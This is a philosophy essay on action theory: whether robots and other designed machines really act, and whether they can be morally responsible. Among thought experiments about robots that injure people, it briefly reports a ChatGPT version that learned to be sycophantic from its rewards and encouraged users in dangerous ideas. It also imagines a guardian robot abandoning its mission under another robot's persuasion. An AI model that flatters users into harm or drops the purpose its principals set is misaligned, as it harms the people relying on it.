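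Some causal theorists have tried to use Frankfurt's idea by requiring the intention to keep causing the movement until it ends. His example of the coasting driver is meant to show that this requirement is too strong, because the driver's readiness to step in need never affect the car. Quick movements, such as an intentional blink, are also a problem for the requirement, as they were for the feedback theory of purpose.

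### Working as it is meant to

An engineer might say more simply that the robot malfunctioned. David Armstrong said something like this about the climber, comparing him to a computer that gives the right output because its internal processes are disorganised. Keil objects that there may be nothing wrong with the climber's practical reasoning. A physiologist also seems to have no reason to classify a nervous hand as malfunctioning, unless she already knows that philosophers want to exclude it.

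The missing standard might come from history. Roloff (2022) argues in *A Teleofunctionalist Solution to the Problem of Deviant Causal Chains of Actions* that a belief and desire must cause an action in the way that their history of selection makes normal. Berent Enç had earlier appealed to evolutionary function. An intention to let go presumably didn't evolve to work by making hands shake.

Yashin thinks that such accounts can't cover a designed device because it has no evolutionary past. This doesn't seem to follow, since a designer's purposes or a period of training could also determine how a machine is meant to work. But training can reward a fault. Suppose the robot spends a month learning, and the plans that overheat its circuit earn the most points because the resulting lurches shut doors. By the end, the robot's history has selected lurching, so the lurch passes the test of history.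 It still fails the test of sensitivity, because it comes at 0.4 metres per second whatever speed the robot plans.

Jesús Aguilar and Joshua Shepherd ask instead whether the route from intention to movement reliably produces matching results, however that route came about. Peacocke had already described a difficult case for this view. By luck, someone's brain contains a substance that stops signals to her muscles from becoming scrambled. When the substance is present, she acts, although she couldn't have relied on it being there. A robot with a loose cable that happens to make contact today is in the same position.

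A defender can plausibly say that the route is reliable as long as the cable is touching, but by the same reasoning the lurch is reliable as long as the circuit overheats in exactly this way. Shepherd responds by asking how regularly the route leads to success across a range of similar circumstances. We then have to decide which circumstances are similar enough to count, and the loose cable case suggests that this decision will sometimes determine whether we say the intention caused the movement in the right way.

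### A second agent in the chain

In 1979 Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from his brain and then stimulates his nerves to produce exactly the movement he intended. This chain is fully sensitive to the patient's intention, because a different intention would have led to a different stimulation. Peacocke nevertheless denied that the patient acts, since agents have to originate their own actions. He therefore added the requirement that the chain from intention to movement must not run through another person's intentions.

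Suppose the cable between the office robot's planning computer and its wheels has snapped. An engineer reads the robot's plan on a screen and types the commands to carry it out. Unlike Ben with his joystick, she aims only to do what the robot planned. On Peacocke's view, the robot still doesn't push the door.

Bishop objected with a case in which the helper does less, just holding together the two ends of a broken wire in a patient's artificial nerve. The patient's movements depend on the helper's intentional action, but they are surely the patient's own, because the helper only serves as a replacement nerve. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* calls Peacocke's ban arbitrary, because causal theorists accept that causes can work through people's actions as well as through wires.

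Bishop thought that feedback explained the difference between the two helpers. On his definition, an agent performs a basic intentional action if and only if:

1. The agent has a basic intention to perform it.
2. Having this intention causes behaviour of the right type.
3. The behaviour is sensitive to the content of the intention.
4. If the process uses feedback, the feedback goes to the agent's central mental processes "if to anyone's".

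When the helper holds the wire, the patient's own brain still monitors and corrects the movement, but in the other case the neurophysiologist does the monitoring herself, so the patient has lost control.

*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* replies that a helper who can connect the brain to the limbs could also connect the limbs to the brain, by passing the information on to the patient. The paper also describes a patient who tries to control her movements by watching fake images in an arrangement of mirrors. She receives feedback and might succeed in moving as she intended, but only by accident. Magill adds the case of a neurophysiologist who detects someone's intention to blink and triggers the blink. Bishop's last condition doesn't exclude this case, because a blink is too quick to need feedback.

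Magill defends Peacocke's ban by distinguishing a chain that depends on someone's intentions from one that runs through them. The man with the wire could refuse to hold it, perhaps because he disapproves of what the patient is about to do, but the signal passes through the wire, not through his decision. The neurophysiologist, by contrast, has to form an intention to produce that particular movement, so that chain runs through an intention. Magill treats someone who installs a switch to block certain actions the same way as the man with the wire. If she lets a movement through, the agent still performs it, just as a prisoner still performs his own actions after someone unties him.

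This distinction gives a sensible answer in the office case. A colleague who pinches the robot's cable together doesn't need to know what it plans to do, but the engineer at the keyboard has to read the plan and select the commands. It is less clear why her selecting them matters so much. If a small program did the same translation, few people would think that it stopped the robot from acting. The engineer's role may matter partly because typing is her own action, with reasons for and against it, and she can see the hand in the gap. That is a good reason to hold her responsible, but it doesn't prove that the robot did nothing.

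### Three brain-computer interfaces

In Yashin's cases, the user of an imagined interface picks an icon by looking at it, and the device reads from his brain activity whether he wants to move or delete it. Some experienced users of real interfaces report that they no longer give separate mental commands. The first user of Neuralink's brain implant said he simply thought about where he wanted the cursor to go. Yashin therefore assumes that, with a good enough device, selecting an icon could be a basic action. If so, basic deviance could occur in a machine outside the agent's body.

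In the first case, the user intends to select a picture so that he can drag it into a folder. The device would have missed his intention if he hadn't accidentally blinked. The blink distorts the recording of his brain activity in a way that makes the device select the picture. Without the intention, the device wouldn't have selected the picture, but Yashin still thinks the causal chain is deviant because the user can't normally control the device by blinking.

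The second case does not involve a blink. One computing error would have made the device miss the user's intention, but another error cancels it out and the device selects the picture. Yashin counts this as deviance too, although both errors occurred outside the user.

The third device is almost perfect, but its designer has attached a module that sometimes swaps one command for the other. This time the module starts to change "select" to "delete" but malfunctions, so the right command goes through. Yashin says that the user acts, because the fault only stopped the module from interfering.

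The three devices are about equally accurate, and the user couldn't tell from his own experience which one he was using. Yashin concludes that the verdict depends on where we draw the boundary of the system that enables the action. The errors in the second case occur inside that system, while the swapping module in the third case is outside it. He thinks the body provides this boundary for ordinary movements, but that with a machine we have to work it out from the design.

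This conclusion would matter for robots because their owners can add and remove parts. Suppose somebody plugged the swapping module into the door robot last week as an accessory. When the module fails to swap "push" for "reverse", the robot pushes the door. If the manufacturer had built the same module into the main circuit board, the same events might count as two internal errors that cancel out. It would be strange if whether the robot acted depended on when somebody attached the module.

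The body may not be such a clear boundary either. Yashin cites Myles Brand's case of Richard, who lost the ability to clap after an injury. A device in his body restores the ability, but a randomiser lets it pass on his brain's signals only some of the time. Brand cautiously concluded that when Richard does clap, the clap is his action. The randomiser is inside Richard's body, yet we treat it much like the module on the third interface.

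Asking what would have happened if the user had intended something else may explain the cases better. When the swapping module fails, the picture would have been deleted if the user had intended to delete it. Yashin doesn't specify the errors in the second case. If the picture would have been selected whatever the user intended, he had no control. But if the second error restores whatever signal the first one lost, it resembles Peacocke's lucky brain substance, and it is hard to see why the selection wouldn't count as the user's action.

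### Control instead of the causal theory

Di Nucci thinks that philosophers should stop trying to repair the causal theory. The climber and the gunman seem not to do what they intended because they lack control, so he proposes to define action by control, in Frankfurt's sense of guidance. He allows that actions have causes, and that intentions may be among them, but denies that we can define an action as something caused by a mental state with the right content.

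Di Nucci argues that no amount of detail in an agent's plan can guarantee control. In his example, Ian plans to shoot Jen through the forehead, and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but halfway there an invisible superhero takes over the bullet and guides it. Di Nucci concludes that Ian didn't kill Jen, because he wasn't in control of the bullet.

But nobody controls a bullet in flight, because, as Keil says against a similar proposal, it flies too fast. If killing someone with a gun required the coasting driver's readiness to intervene, no gunman would ever kill anyone that way. Di Nucci could say that aiming well is a kind of control, but he would then have to explain why a good aim counts as control and a lucky one doesn't, which is close to the question Davidson couldn't answer.

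Alfred Mele objects that guidance itself relies on mental causes, since the driver is satisfied with how the car is moving only because he has some desire or intention about it. Di Nucci answers that the driver may intend only to get home. Coasting doesn't interfere with that, so he lets the car coast without intending to coast. This is a good point against requiring an intention that matches each action exactly, but it doesn't show that he could guide the car without wanting anything. His wish to get home seems to make him ready to brake.

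Keil makes the opposite complaint about causal theorists who assume control without explaining it. A theory that explains action by ordinary causes has to explain control the same way. Shepherd attempts this in *The Shape of Agency*, which offers accounts of control and non-deviant causation within the causal tradition. If he succeeds, the climber's lack of control is a reason to improve the causal theory rather than abandon it.

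Di Nucci doesn't discuss machines, but his proposal would make it easier for them to count as acting. We could check whether the robot can keep its movement on course, as the correcting robot did when it went round the chair, without having to find a belief and a desire whose contents match the push. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching slides, quotes Frankfurt's view that spiders too can be active or passive in the movements of their bodies, and that this contrast is the same in spiders as in people. On this approach, a robot that corrects its course would have a fair claim to be acting, even if Baker is right that no machine can form an intention.

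It wouldn't follow that the robot acts intentionally. Frankfurt reserved that description for movements that an agent more or less deliberately and self-consciously intends, so Baker could raise her objection there. Someone could also deny that the robot acts at all, on the grounds that it is only a collection of mechanisms like the circuit that steadies its wheels, with no agent to guide the movement. The robot's control over the push also wouldn't show why it made it. If it valued both stopping a draught and keeping out noise, it could steer equally well for either reason. It could also steer perfectly towards a goal that an engineer had given it because she wanted someone hurt.

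## Whether a designed machine's acts are its own

An engineer has a grudge against a colleague who stands in the office doorway at noon every day with one hand on the frame. She builds a robot that values a warm room and learns for itself how doors and draughts work. She has calculated that its own reasoning will lead it to push the door shut at noon on Friday. She stays at home that day. The robot detects a draught, works out how to stop it and shuts the door, crushing her colleague's fingers.

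The robot was pursuing a goal, and its plan produced the push in the ordinary way. Nobody was steering it or had recorded the movement in advance. This is a design case, a thought experiment in which someone makes an agent so that it will behave in a certain way. The engineer is plainly to blame, but it is less clear whether the push was also the robot's own act or whether the robot was only a complicated tool she used to reach a door from home.

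### Ted's guns

Berkich thinks that a designed machine never acts in its own right. On his page for Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he argues this from the story of Ted, a paranoid survivalist who keeps a gun pointed at the door of his shack. After twenty hours Ted nods off for a moment, which frightens him, so he rigs strings and pulleys to fire the gun when anyone opens the door. If the device kills the postman, it makes far more sense to attribute the killing to Ted, and put him in a secure psychiatric hospital, than to attribute it to the device.

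Berkich then supposes that Ted is also a brilliant and wealthy roboticist. Ted builds R2D3, which looks like a dustbin on wheels and has three arms ending in automatic guns. R2D3 uses cameras to find faces, compares them with a database of friends, and treats anyone who doesn't match as a foe. Whenever Ted opens the door and talks to someone in a normal voice, R2D3 adds that person to the database, so the postman is safe. When the postman falls ill, a substitute walks into the yard and R2D3, working perfectly, kills him. Berkich thinks sending R2D3 to the hospital would be as silly as sending the strings. We would scrap it, but only to prevent more deaths.

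He says that Ted has original agency, which is agency a thing has in its own right. The strings and R2D3 have only derived agency, which they get from their maker. Berkich generalises this into an argument about every possible machine:

1. An agent must have original agency.
2. Anything designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Anything with only derived agency lacks original agency.
4. Every machine must be designed and programmed.
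5. Therefore, no machine can be an agent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "original" could mean two things. If it means that nobody gave the agent its abilities, machines lack original agency, but so does Anna, who got many of her abilities from parents and teachers, so agents don't need it. If it means that the agent's acts are its own and not merely somebody else's, agents plausibly do need it, but Berkich has to show that designed things can't have it. That requires showing that designed machines are like the moon, which would stop shining without the sun, and not like a candle lit from another candle, which keeps burning when you take the other one away.

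The stories about Ted don't show this, because they are about whom we would lock up. Suppose Ted trains a guard dog to attack anyone he hasn't introduced to it, and the dog kills a substitute postman. We would send Ted to the hospital and put the dog down to prevent more deaths, just as we would scrap R2D3. But the dog certainly attacked the man. Our reluctance to punish R2D3 is therefore a reason to doubt that it is responsible, but not that it acts.

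R2D3 is also a fairly easy case, because it learns which faces are familiar, but Ted decided from the start what should happen to strangers. Even if the killing is entirely Ted's act, the acts of a robot that had learned more for itself might be at least partly its own.

### Learning and surprise

Berkich answers several objections. Some machines are designed by other machines, but he says their agency is still derived, at two or more removes. Others learn from rewards and punishments, or come from programs that someone evolved over many generations. He says their agency derives from whoever gives the rewards or directs the evolution. A machine might also surprise its designer, perhaps by behaving more reasonably than she expected. Berkich replies that complicated and adaptive design is still design, and that the designer, never the machine, deserves praise for the surprise.

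He gives essentially the same reply to learning and to surprise, that there is a person further back in the chain of causes. This is a good reply to surprise, since even a forgotten timer can surprise the person who set it. But learning changes the machine itself, and the machine may learn something that nobody put there.

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it played better as they took away human input, though they had still given it the goal of winning. When AlphaZero made a move no person had thought of, its goal came from the developers, but its knowledge of the position didn't. Chai and Railton note that people set most AI systems' ultimate goals at present, but they don't think agency requires this.

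Sometimes a machine doesn't learn the goal its trainers intended. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a version of ChatGPT that learned that it got rewards for positive responses, and became so sycophantic that it encouraged users to pursue dangerous ideas. The people who set up the rewards caused this without intending to. The paper concludes that AI agents already promote goals of their own. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) defends the opposite view, that AI systems have no meaningful agency because their "intentions" come from outside. It adds that AI systems are more like tools because manufacturers modify the ones that don't serve their purpose. But parents also correct their children, and we don't conclude for that reason that the children are tools.

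One of Berkich's own examples is a problem for his reply. He imagines R2D3 unexpectedly sparing the substitute postman, and says that only its designer, Ted, would deserve praise. We might praise Ted's engineering, but we can hardly credit him with mercy, because he built the robot to shoot strangers. If the gun had jammed, nobody would deserve credit for mercy. But if R2D3 had learned that people carrying mailbags are harmless, what it had learned would explain why the postman survived, and Ted's purposes would explain only why the postman was in danger.

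The premise that every machine must be programmed is also hard to reconcile with Berkich's remark in *Machine Intentions* that evolved programs, strictly speaking, have no programmer. He could count a program as programmed if someone merely directed its evolution, but people may also be programmed in that broad sense.

In *Term Paper Topics*, from Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, Berkich retells the story of Ted and asks how human beings can be any more autonomous than R2D3 if our minds are also the result of mechanical processes.

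### A robot to guard a sleeper

Berkich presents derived agency as the counterpart of derived intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness. In Philosophy Now's *Minds and Machines*, Dennett gives the example of a map of Dublin, which is about the layout of the city's streets, as your thoughts are about whatever you are thinking of. Many people believe that the map gets its meaning from the people who make and use it, but that thoughts have meaning in their own right.

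Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues that our thoughts get their meaning in the same way as a machine's states. He begins with an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state whenever it accepts a quarter. Someone moves it to Panama, where for some years such machines couldn't distinguish the quarter-balboa from a quarter. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the same state now means that it has received a quarter-balboa, and accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake. Philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor would agree that the meaning of a machine's states depends on us in this way, but they deny that the meaning of our own states depends on anyone.

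Dennett then asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and that the only way is to hibernate until 2401 in a capsule that needs energy and protection for over four hundred years. You could install the capsule somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through the site. So you put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move out of danger. Other people may do the same, so your robot must also be able to compete or form alliances with theirs.

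You can't give the robot instructions while you are unconscious, and you can't foresee everything that will happen in four centuries, so it has to make plans you never had. Some of its projects might last a hundred years, and some might be bad for you. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission. To manage all this, it would have to keep track of its own internal states, and it could probably tell you a lot about them. But according to the view Dennett is attacking, it would never really plan or decide anything, because it is only an artefact you made for your own purposes.

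This case is much harder for Berkich than R2D3 is. Suppose the robot spends eighty years digging a canal to cool its generator. You wanted to stay alive, but you never thought of a canal. To say that the robot's agency is entirely yours, Berkich has to attribute the digging to you, even though you were unconscious throughout and might have thought it a terrible idea.

Dennett doesn't think this story alone refutes his opponents. He mainly argues that their view has an unwelcome consequence for people. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of living things as "survival machines" for their genes, because genes can't react quickly or intelligently on their own behalf. This puts us in the robot's position and our genes in the sleeper's. If the robot's meanings and plans are merely derived because it exists for the sake of something else's survival, then so are ours.

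### Makers without minds

The obvious reply is that you intended the robot to protect you, while genes and natural selection had no intentions for Anna. Berkich could say that agency can derive only from an agent, so people have original agency because nobody designed them.

Dennett agrees that genes have no intelligence and that evolution has no foresight. But he argues that natural selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another without representing any reasons. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm they make. He concludes that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does, and that ours derives from it just as a robot's derives from us.

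Whether natural selection literally has reasons is debatable, but the argument about agency doesn't require that it does. If a process with no purposes can produce people who act, then an agent's abilities needn't come from another agent. It would be strange if a maker with purposes could produce only things that don't act. If an engineer built one robot and an identical one evolved without a designer on a distant planet, Berkich's reply implies that only the evolved robot could act, even if both had the same thoughts and behaved the same way. It also implies that if Anna discovered that superintelligent creators had made her, as Putnam imagined, she would have to conclude that she had never acted.

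Someone could accept these results, since Dretske himself accepted that a machine's history can determine whether it has reasons. He told Dennett that we could build an artefact that acquired original intentionality by learning, but not one that had it when it was new. On that view, the sleeper's robot might begin with only borrowed meanings and have its own a few years later. Dennett saw no reason why learning should count and evolution shouldn't. Dretske's view doesn't support Berkich, because it allows a designed machine to acquire what Berkich says it can never have.

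Baker argued that computers can't act, but she didn't think that an object was deficient because somebody had made it for a purpose. *Machine Intentions* quotes her examples of things that are neither clearly artefacts nor clearly natural, such as computer programs that mutate and reproduce, and viruses engineered to kill cancer cells. Dennett mentions a more familiar example, the laying hen, which people have redesigned by breeding. When a hen runs across the yard to get grain, the breeders' work may explain why a hen of that kind is there, but the hen is the one running. Berkich could answer that breeders only modified an animal that could already act. That is true, but then being designed for someone else's purposes isn't enough to take away a thing's agency.

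### What remains of the distinction

If Dennett is right, nothing sharply separates beings with original agency from things with derived agency. But Ted's strings and the sleeper's robot still differ greatly. Dennett's example is a newly hatched cuckoo, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the other chicks would compete with it for attention, but the cuckoo surely has no idea of this. A cold-blooded murderer, by contrast, knows exactly what he is doing and why. Dennett thinks there are many degrees in between. R2D3 is nearer to the cuckoo, because it represents some faces as friendly but doesn't represent why Ted wants strangers dead. The sleeper's robot represents threats to the capsule and chooses its plans accordingly.

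A thing's goals can also differ from the interests it exists to serve. Prospect's *What drives the human* describes Stanovich's distinction between serving the interests of one's genes and fulfilling one's own goals. A craving for fat and sugar helped people survive when food was scarce, but someone who wants to stay healthy today may have good reason to resist it. The sleeper's robot could likewise adopt a project that no longer protects the sleeper, whereas the strings can fail Ted but can't pursue a different goal.

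Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If someone moved the door of the shack, Ted would have to rig up his strings again, so the strings would count as an agent only together with Ted. The sleeper's robot would change its plans while the sleeper stayed asleep. In this sense, a machine's agency is derived to the extent that its maker has to do the adapting.

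None of these differences requires a machine to have chosen its own ultimate goals. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that AI systems can have a minimal kind of agency even though people set the goals these systems ultimately serve. Popa's example is a program that monitors people's mental health and may overestimate the risk of self-harm when the information is unclear. A full explanation of this has to mention that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa concludes that the program isn't morally responsible, but doesn't conclude that it has no agency.

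Ferreira (2026) goes further in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, arguing that where an agent's goals came from doesn't decide whether it is autonomous. Ferreira calls an agent delegated if somebody has authorised it to act on their behalf and can revoke that mandate, and autonomous otherwise. Delegated agents are still agents, as a lawyer is when she acts for a client. The sleeper's robot is hard to classify this way because the sleeper can't revoke anything until 2401.

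A creature's agency can be derived from an operator even when the meaning of its thoughts is not. Baker also mentions robo-rats, which are live rats with electrodes that direct their movements. Suppose the electrodes work directly on the nerves in a rat's legs. If perceptions are ever about anything, the rat's perception of a wall is about the wall without any help from the operator. But when the operator turns the rat left, the turn is the operator's doing, and the rat's thoughts make no difference to where it goes.

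Design needn't have this effect. The engineer with the grudge relied on the robot's goal of a warm room and what it had learned about draughts, rather than bypassing them. Her purpose explains why a robot with that goal was in the office on Friday, and the robot's goal explains why it shut the door and why it would have left the door alone if there had been no draught. She used the robot to hurt someone, but the robot can still have acted, just as Anna can when someone uses her by opening a window and waiting for her to get up. A sceptic can doubt that the robot has real goals or thoughts, perhaps because it isn't conscious, but that would be just as good a reason to doubt that an identical robot that nobody had designed acts.

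## Whether a designed machine can be responsible

The robot stops at the half-open door and detects a man's hand in the gap. It knows that a closing door can crush fingers, and that the man will move his hand if it waits a few seconds. It considers waiting, decides that stopping the draught matters more, and pushes the door. The door crushes two of the man's fingers.

Even if the robot acted intentionally, its maker decided how much it would care about people's hands compared with a warm room, and it pushed because she made it care so little about hands. If the man resents the robot, it could answer that it never chose its values. Whether this is a good excuse depends partly on whether the same answer would excuse a person.

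The maker may well be to blame, but that doesn't settle the matter, because blaming one agent doesn't use up the blame available for another. If a gang leader brings up a boy to steal, we can blame the leader for the upbringing and still blame the boy for the burglaries he commits at thirty. Excusing the robot also wouldn't show that it did nothing wrong. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for them, so a robot might wrong the man without being a fitting target of blame. (Semler thinks that AI systems could in principle be moral agents, but that existing ones lack the mental states that intentional action requires.)

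### Professor Plum's four histories

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism is true. Derk Pereboom tried to refute them with four cases about Professor Plum, who murders Ms White for selfish reasons.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists four conditions that Plum meets in every case. Different compatibilists have proposed each one as enough for responsibility. Plum acts from his own character, and nobody forces him. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He is moderately responsive to reasons, including moral ones. He can understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them.

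Only the explanation of Plum's selfishness changes across the cases. To apply them to the robot, suppose that it assigns a value of 10 to pushing the door shut at once and 4 to waiting for the hand to move. If it subtracts 20 for crushing a hand, the value of pushing at once falls to −10, so it waits. If it subtracts only 5, the value falls to 5, which is still more than the 4 for waiting, so it pushes.

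| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Why the robot subtracts only 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts deliberating | An engineer lowers the number by radio just before the robot decides |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life | The engineer chose 5 when she built the robot |
| 3 | His home and community trained him rigorously | Months among people who reward quick work and ignore bruises brought the number down |
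| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world made him that way | The robot evolved that way without a designer |

In Case 1, Plum would not have killed White if the neuroscientists had left him alone, and Pereboom expects us to agree that he isn't responsible. Pereboom then claims that no difference between one case and the next gives a principled reason to think Plum becomes responsible. For example, he thinks it is irrelevant whether the neuroscientists did their work a few seconds or forty years before the murder. In every case, causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision. Pereboom concludes that this is why Plum isn't responsible in any of them, including Case 4.

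A natural objection is that nobody is manipulating Plum in Case 4. Pereboom replies that we would still excuse Plum if the manipulator were a machine that had formed spontaneously, with no designer. This reply is fairly good, since a brain tumour can excuse someone just as a hypnotist can.

A compatibilist might do better to say that responsibility comes in degrees. Plum might have a complete excuse in Case 1, progressively weaker ones in Cases 2 and 3, and none in Case 4. Pereboom could answer that replacing programmers with parents doesn't explain why the excuse gets weaker. But the explanation may be that a child usually has some chance to question what his parents teach him, while Plum had no chance to question the button.

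Even if Pereboom's argument works, robots are no less responsible than people. The robot wouldn't be responsible for the push, and Anna wouldn't be responsible for anything she had ever done. Someone who wants to excuse the robot and still blame Anna has to find a relevant difference between Case 2 and Case 4, and Pereboom argues that there isn't one.

### A life planned from the zygote

Alfred Mele described a more extreme version of Case 2. A goddess, Diana, knows the laws of her deterministic universe and everything about its present state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman named Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who has ideal self-control. Thirty years later, he deliberates rationally, judges a certain action best, and does it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

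Plum's neuroscientists gave an otherwise ordinary person a selfish tendency, whereas Diana made the whole of Ernie and deduced exactly what he would do. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, counts both Ernie and the Plum of Case 2 as designed, and notes that the neuroscientists are more like human designers because they can make mistakes. Nobody overrode existing values in making Ernie, just as nobody does in making a new robot.

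Patrick Todd suggested that the story shows at most that Ernie isn't responsible for what Diana wanted. Ernie would have done many other things in thirty years that she foresaw but had no interest in. Mele also has a version in which Diana wants Ernie to do everything he does.

If Ernie is excused because he is part of a plan, identical robots could differ in responsibility. A manufacturer might carelessly build ten thousand robots identical to the one built by the engineer with the grudge, without thinking about hands at all. The engineer's robot would then have an excuse that the others lacked, although all of them would push in the same circumstances for the same reasons. The plan greatly affects how much we should blame the engineer, but it is harder to see why it should affect the robot's responsibility.

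The same problem arises if we suppose that Ernie's atoms came together in Mary in the ordinary way. A man exactly like him would have grown up and done the same thing after the same deliberation. If we blamed this man but excused Ernie, we would be excusing Ernie because of a fact about Diana that makes no difference to what Ernie is like.

Some compatibilists conclude that Ernie is responsible. Michael McKenna calls this a hard-line reply. A soft-line reply, in his terms, is that such an agent isn't responsible because he differs from ordinary people in some relevant way. Harry Frankfurt took the hard line, saying that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Gary Watson agreed, and added that if a history does remove someone's responsibility, it does so by leaving him without one of the capacities that responsibility requires. On this view, the door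 robot isn't excused just because someone chose its values.

### Ann, Beth and the new robot

The hard line is less attractive in another of Mele's cases. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but has decided after years of careful reflection that she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the competing ones. Beth now loves working all day, and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

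Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself, and that Beth isn't, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological way. If he is right, autonomy depends on history. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä applied this idea to robots. They noted that sceptics about machine responsibility usually pick a capacity that robots lack, and that roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. They therefore granted that robots might one day have consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. They argued that such robots still might not be responsible, because engineering a robot is more like brainwashing Beth than bringing up a child.

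Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values for anyone to eradicate. Hakli and Mäkelä answer this with Mele's example of a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. If the agent can't get rid of these values or greatly weaken them, and didn't arrange to have them, Mele calls them compelled. The argument about robots then goes like this:

1. A robot needs some objective from the start, because without one it would have no motivation to do anything, even to learn.
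2. It didn't arrange to have this objective, and it can't get rid of it.
3. The objective is therefore compelled, and so isn't authentically the robot's own.
4. This undermines the robot's responsibility for actions rooted in the objective.

This argument has the advantage of covering robots that learn. The door robot may have found out for itself how draughts work, and its maker may never have predicted that it would push this door, but it learned in order to achieve an objective that she gave it.

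The argument may also excuse people, because Hakli and Mäkelä accept that values can be compelled even if no agent put them there. A newborn baby wants warmth, food and to avoid pain. She didn't choose these wants, and as an adult she won't be able to decide to stop minding pain. If an objective of this kind undermines responsibility for everything that develops from it, few people are responsible for much.

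Hakli and Mäkelä reply to a similar worry by saying that it matters what kind of process determines someone's character, not just that something determines it. They describe a man whose tyrannical soldier father raises him to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, but after a couple of years of killing he starts to feel uncomfortable. He gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot doing the same.

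We can imagine a robot revising its values in the same way, at least if it has more than one basic concern. The son changed because killing made him uncomfortable, and he presumably never chose to be someone who would feel that way. Suppose the door robot began with a strong wish for warm rooms and a weak concern for people. After seeing a few injuries, it might come to think that warmth wasn't worth them. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that a robot can't really revise what its maker gave it. But that would be a claim about the robot's abilities, while their argument was supposed to depend only on its history, and they had already granted that it can reflect on its values and adopt those best supported by reasons.

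Some philosophers think a robot could still be partly responsible as a member of a team that includes people. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, reply that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. So if Ben picked the destination and the robot picked the moment to push, the robot would bear none of the blame.

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* similarly argues that a machine can deserve praise only if outside humans don't supply all of its rules and all of the mechanisms that give it rules. The paper concludes that with foreseeable technology machines will have no responsibility for their behaviour and people will keep all of it. Even if the condition for praise is reasonable, this conclusion seems too quick, because perhaps nobody is responsible, as Sparrow argued about autonomous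 weapons.

### Design as covert manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares machines with companies. A company is also an artificial thing that people create for a purpose, and most people think it can be to blame for dumping waste in a river. Courtenage holds that a responsible agent must control its actions, intend them, and know what harm they will do. He argues that a suitable machine could intend its actions and know about the harm, so it might seem as responsible as a company.

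Courtenage thinks machines fail the requirement of control. Suppose someone secretly blocks all of Ben's options except those that would make a certain man suffer. Ben can still be responsible, because he may have wanted to do what he did. But if someone secretly makes Ben unable to form any intention except to harm the man, Ben isn't responsible, even though he feels perfectly free. Courtenage compares design to this second kind of interference, because a machine's makers have to shape what it wants in order to rely on it to achieve their goal.

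A company's founders also shape its goals, but Courtenage says that the company has human members whose wills its design does not control. Its board can adopt a new environmental policy because the directors care about a river. A machine's owner can also change its goals, but the owner isn't part of the machine. Courtenage therefore holds that a company's design only partly controls it, and that only total manipulation excuses an agent.

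That last claim looks false. We would still excuse Anna for slamming the door if a hypnotist gave her one overwhelming desire to slam it and left the rest of her mind unchanged. Courtenage could give up the claim, but he would then need another explanation of why companies are responsible. If he keeps it, a robot that got some of its values from its maker and others from the people around it might be responsible too.

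Courtenage also considers two ways a machine might escape its design. The first is randomness. If Anna rolls dice to decide whether to push the door, she is responsible because she chose to rely on the dice, but a robot with a built-in randomiser didn't choose to rely on it. This is convincing, and a robot whose pushes depended on chance would seem less responsible, if anything. The second is for the machine to rewrite its own program. Courtenage answers that the machine would judge any change by standards that came from the original program, so it could never escape its design. That is probably true, but people also have to use the values they already have to decide which ones to change.

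He does allow one possible exception, a design so general that its influence is too weak to excuse the machine. His example is a robot with the goal of making people happy by being happy itself, which has to learn how to do this from people who seem happy. He compares the design's influence to that of teachers, which doesn't stop us from being free, but he doesn't say how weak the influence would have to be.

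Whether a robot can be responsible may depend on whether it can revise its goals in response to good reasons, rather than on how general those goals are. Suppose the door robot's only original goal was to keep the office pleasant, and it learned from careless staff that bruised fingers don't matter. If nothing could ever change its mind about this, the generality of its goal seems a poor reason to blame it. A robot that began with a very specific goal, but could come to see the harm to the man's fingers as a good reason to give that goal up, would be a better candidate for blame.

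### Making a machine without choosing its values

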